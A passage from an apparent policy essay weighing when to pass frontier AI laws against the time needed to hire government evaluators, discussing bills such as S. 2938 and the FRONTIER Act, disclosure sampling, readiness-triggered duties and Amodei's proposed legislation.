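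If that rate continued, a one-year delay would allow a little over three doublings, or roughly a tenfold increase. Over two years, the time the EU took to start enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the increase would be about a hundredfold. Longer tasks do not translate directly into greater danger, and the trend could slow, but if a government waits to hire, the models its staff learned to test may be long out of date.

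Rapid progress also supports Ball's worry that rules will become outdated. A law passed now may contain a threshold that makes no sense in 2028. This is a good reason to let an agency update the technical details, and that agency would need experts. It is a weaker reason to delay basic duties, such as giving the government access to a model or reporting a serious incident, because those are unlikely to become obsolete.

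Acting early can also do harm. Matthew Barnett, in a reply to Tabarrok, noted that about 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, which is a generous assumption, a one-year pause would have to lower the risk of human extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points to benefit people alive today. For a 30-day delay the figure would be about 0.06 points, and reviewing one model would not stop everyone else's research. Barnett's argument is therefore much more relevant to a long pause than to the American AI Security Act.

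A badly timed law could do more damage. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an AI evaluation program. Companies could not deploy an advanced system without meeting requirements such as handing over detailed information about it, and violations would cost them at least $1 million a day. Fast-track federal hiring usually takes at least 90 days, so the program might have to begin before its staff had started work.

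Waiting also makes it harder to change the system later. Companies are about to choose their own auditors under the September accord, which, according to Crowell & Moring, Trump called "self-policing". In a few years those auditors will have clients, methods and lobbyists, and a government that wants a different system will have to take business away from them.

### Between the two extremes

**Passing rules and paying for staff together** avoids having to choose which comes first. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that it would have required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents and authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill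 Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

Large packages give opponents more to object to. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. H.R. 9363, the separate bill on CAISI, has faced less difficulty in committee, but it would authorize only a fifth of the money in the original draft. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models.

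**Disclosure laws** need fewer staff. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give regulators a year to decide what companies must disclose. Testing whether the disclosures are true still takes experts, but the agency can test only a sample. Suppose five companies each publish three safety reports a year, and the agency thoroughly tests five of the 15, chosen at random. Each company then has about a 74% chance of having at least one report tested. Under the same assumptions as before, this would take 50 person-months, or five people, compared with 15 people to review every new model.

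Disclosure would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model that it had described honestly, but it would give outsiders a chance to object and show regulators where they needed stronger rules. A disclosure requirement is also relatively easy to change, so Ball's support for SB 53 is consistent with his fear of being locked in.

Congress could also impose **duties that begin only once an agency is ready**. For example, mandatory reviews might start after the NSA has completed three trial reviews within 30 days each. Companies would know what was coming, and the agency would have a clear goal to hire for. But an administration that disliked the law could keep the agency from ever becoming ready, much as the FEC still lacks the commissioners it needs to open an investigation. A deadline, perhaps 18 months after the law passed, would prevent this, although the agency might then have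 to start with too few people.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's evaluation standards while federal agencies keep the final decision. This could help during the wait, since the centers already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. They do not depend on money from AI companies, so they are a better source of outside expertise than the companies' own auditors.

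Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants more legislation than most of these proposals call for. In September he called for a slowdown and offered outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, according to New Jersey 101.5. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

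Most of Amodei's plan could begin with borrowed expertise, because outsiders would do much of the testing. The exception is the power to block training, because an official who used it would have to judge an unfinished model and defend the decision against a company that knew far more about it. The 60-day waiting period would need fewer experts because tracking the time takes no technical skill, but someone would have to decide whether a model was "much stronger" and check that the company wasn't already using it. Amodei runs one of the companies that would have to obey these rules, and smaller competitors might find them harder to afford. Congress should therefore get advice on the details from people who don't work for him.

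Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more emphasis on reforming institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will determine how fast it changes society. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. A government can start much of the work of building resilience without a new AI law, for instance by hiring engineers to repair old systems at a benefits ministry or a water utility. Those engineers would be useful even if Congress later chose the wrong rules for frontier models.
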